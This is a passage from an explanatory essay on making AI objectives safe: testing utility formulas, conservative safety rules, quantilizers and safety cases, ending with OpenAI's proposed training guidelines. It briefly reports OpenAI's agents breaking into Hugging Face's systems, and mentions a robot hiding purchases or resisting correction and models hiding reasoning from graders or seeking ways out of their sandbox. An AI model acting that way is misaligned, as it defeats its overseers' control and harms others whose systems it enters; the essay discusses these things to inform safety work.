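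Testing gives a clearer measure of confidence. If Alice judges 3,000 randomly chosen outcomes and agrees with the formula every time, we can be about 95 percent confident that the formula is wrong for fewer than one outcome in a thousand. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would have to judge about three million outcomes, which would take about four years of full-time work at ten seconds each.

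Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without needing help, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of a perfect record. They also warn that the tests could stop being representative if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

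Random tests are even less representative of what an optimizing system will do, since it selects outcomes for their high scores. It makes more sense to have a search program find the outcomes that the formula scores highest, and then have people judge them. For the coffee robot, such a search would soon produce cups of hot water.

Such a search is reassuring only if it is about as powerful as the system that will use the formula, and only if people can recognize a bad outcome. They might not notice, for example, that a chatbot is slowly making its users less intelligent. Designers should also keep some tests secret from whoever repairs the formula, so that nobody can tailor the formula to pass those tests.

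### Methods that need less accuracy

Designers can choose a method that depends less on the formula's accuracy instead of trying to improve the formula. For instance, they can use a conservative safety rule, which excludes every dangerous action but also many harmless ones. A rule that the coffee robot's arm must never move faster than 25 centimetres a second near a person will sometimes slow it down unnecessarily. But designers only have to judge that arm movements below this speed won't injure anyone, without ranking all the outcomes the rule permits.

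Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has nothing to gain by going further. For example, a robot required to keep to a speed limit can fully comply, but one required to make Alice as safe as possible might lock her in her bedroom.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" lists several rules that designers could probably implement soon. For example, a computer could provably refuse access to anyone without the correct password, and AI hardware could provably stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date. A DNA synthesizer could provably be unable to make certain pathogens, but somebody still has to decide which pathogens to prohibit, and the machine might make a dangerous one that is missing from the list. Safety rules also don't give a system a good goal. If a coffee robot's utility function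 counts hot water as coffee, a speed limit won't stop the robot from bringing hot water.

Designers can also rely on people to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose that no mistake in the robot's shopping can cost more than £10 a day, and that Alice reviews its purchases once a week. Then she will lose at most £70 before she can stop it, whatever the mistake is. This assumes that she notices the problem and that the robot doesn't hide purchases or resist correction. It also assumes that she can undo the harm or live with it. A weekly review is no protection against scalding, which takes a second. (A robot that is confident it knows what Alice wants may also stop deferring to her, as the fully updated one did.)

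Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a third method in 2016. Her "quantilizer" uses a utility function without maximizing it:

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. It might describe how likely a competent human helper would be to take that action.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top part of the ranking, so that the actions in it have a total probability of q under the base distribution.
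4. Choose one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 0.01, the system acts like a helper on a day in their top 1 percent, as measured by the utility function.

The system is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. This limit holds however harm is measured, and it covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, so designers can use it without a formula for harm.

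Suppose a human helper would cause a disaster once in a million errands, and the utility function wrongly gives the highest score to the action that causes it. A maximizer will take that action every time it is available. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take it at most once in 10,000 errands. Reducing q to 0.001 would make the system more effective if the utility function is good, but would also raise the limit to one disaster in 1,000 errands.

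The guarantee depends on someone judging that the base distribution is safe enough. If human helpers in fact cause disasters once in 1,000 errands, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause them once in ten errands. A designer who trains a network to imitate helpers also has to judge whether the network ever does things no helper would do. These judgments are easier than judging a complete utility function, because people have long experience of how helpers behave.

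Repeated decisions weaken the limit quickly. If the system quantilizes ten successive decisions separately, some sequences of actions could become 100¹⁰ times as likely as they were for the helper, which leaves no useful guarantee. The designer can avoid this by applying the method once to a whole plan. A quantilizer will also rarely choose a plan that people would almost never think of, however good it is, so it suits tasks in which a very good human performance is enough.

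### Safety cases

Most systems will need a combination of these methods, and somebody has to decide whether the combination is good enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries often make this decision with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It divides a general claim into more specific ones and gives the support for each. An imaginary safety case for using the coffee robot in Alice's flat might include these claims:

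| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| In the model, the arm never exceeds 25 cm a second near a person | A proof that a program has checked |
| The real arm behaves as the model assumes | 500 hours of measurements |
| A knock at that speed would not injure a frail person | Medical studies and a doctor's judgment |
| The robot poses no other serious danger in the flat | A week in which nurses, engineers and Alice's family looked for one |

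All four claims matter, but only the first has a proof. The last is the hardest to support, and it resembles an adequacy claim because it covers dangers nobody has listed. Because the engineers state the claims separately, a critic can accept the proof and still object that nobody tested the robot after dark. If Alice's young grandson moves in, the third claim will no longer cover everyone in the flat.

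Engineers disagree about how much of a safety case to write in formal logic. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 2010 that people should separate doubts about whether the claims are true from doubts about whether the conclusion follows from them. If engineers write the argument in logic, a program can check whether the conclusion follows, and reviewers can concentrate on whether the claims are true. A program can also show immediately which conclusions would no longer follow if a particular claim were false.

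Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, reviewed proposals of this kind in 2015 and found little evidence that the benefits were worth the cost. Formal notation might also make an argument harder to read for doctors, pilots and other people whose judgment is needed. Many bad arguments are also logically valid. For example, "this machine is safe" follows from "slow machines are safe" and "this machine is slow". A program that checks only the logic would accept this argument, but the first premise is false because a slow machine can still spill hot coffee on someone.

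Their disagreement is partly about how many of the serious mistakes in real safety cases are gaps in logic, which researchers could measure. At least one famous failure had a different cause. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe anyway. A program that checked the logic would probably not have flagged this assumption. But Rushby's approach would be more useful for a safety case with thousands of claims, where a reader could easily miss one that has no support.

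AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI proposed guidelines for training advanced models by reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, a developer would write a structured safety argument before training begins. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would be accountable for the argument and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

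The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists safeguards that such an argument could draw on. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, and would have earlier versions of the model in training look for ways out of its isolated environment. They would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. If an urgent alert went unanswered for too long, training would stop automatically.

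Engineers can specify some of these safeguards precisely. For example, they can partly prove that no message from this computer reaches the internet, and they can test this by attacking the system. Behaving as people intend is much harder to specify, and the reviewers will have to judge from tests and records whether a model has learned to do it. Giving each reviewer a veto lets one worried person stop a run. The veto will help less if the reviewers all work for the same company, read the same document and share the same hopes for the model.

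OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or after release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.
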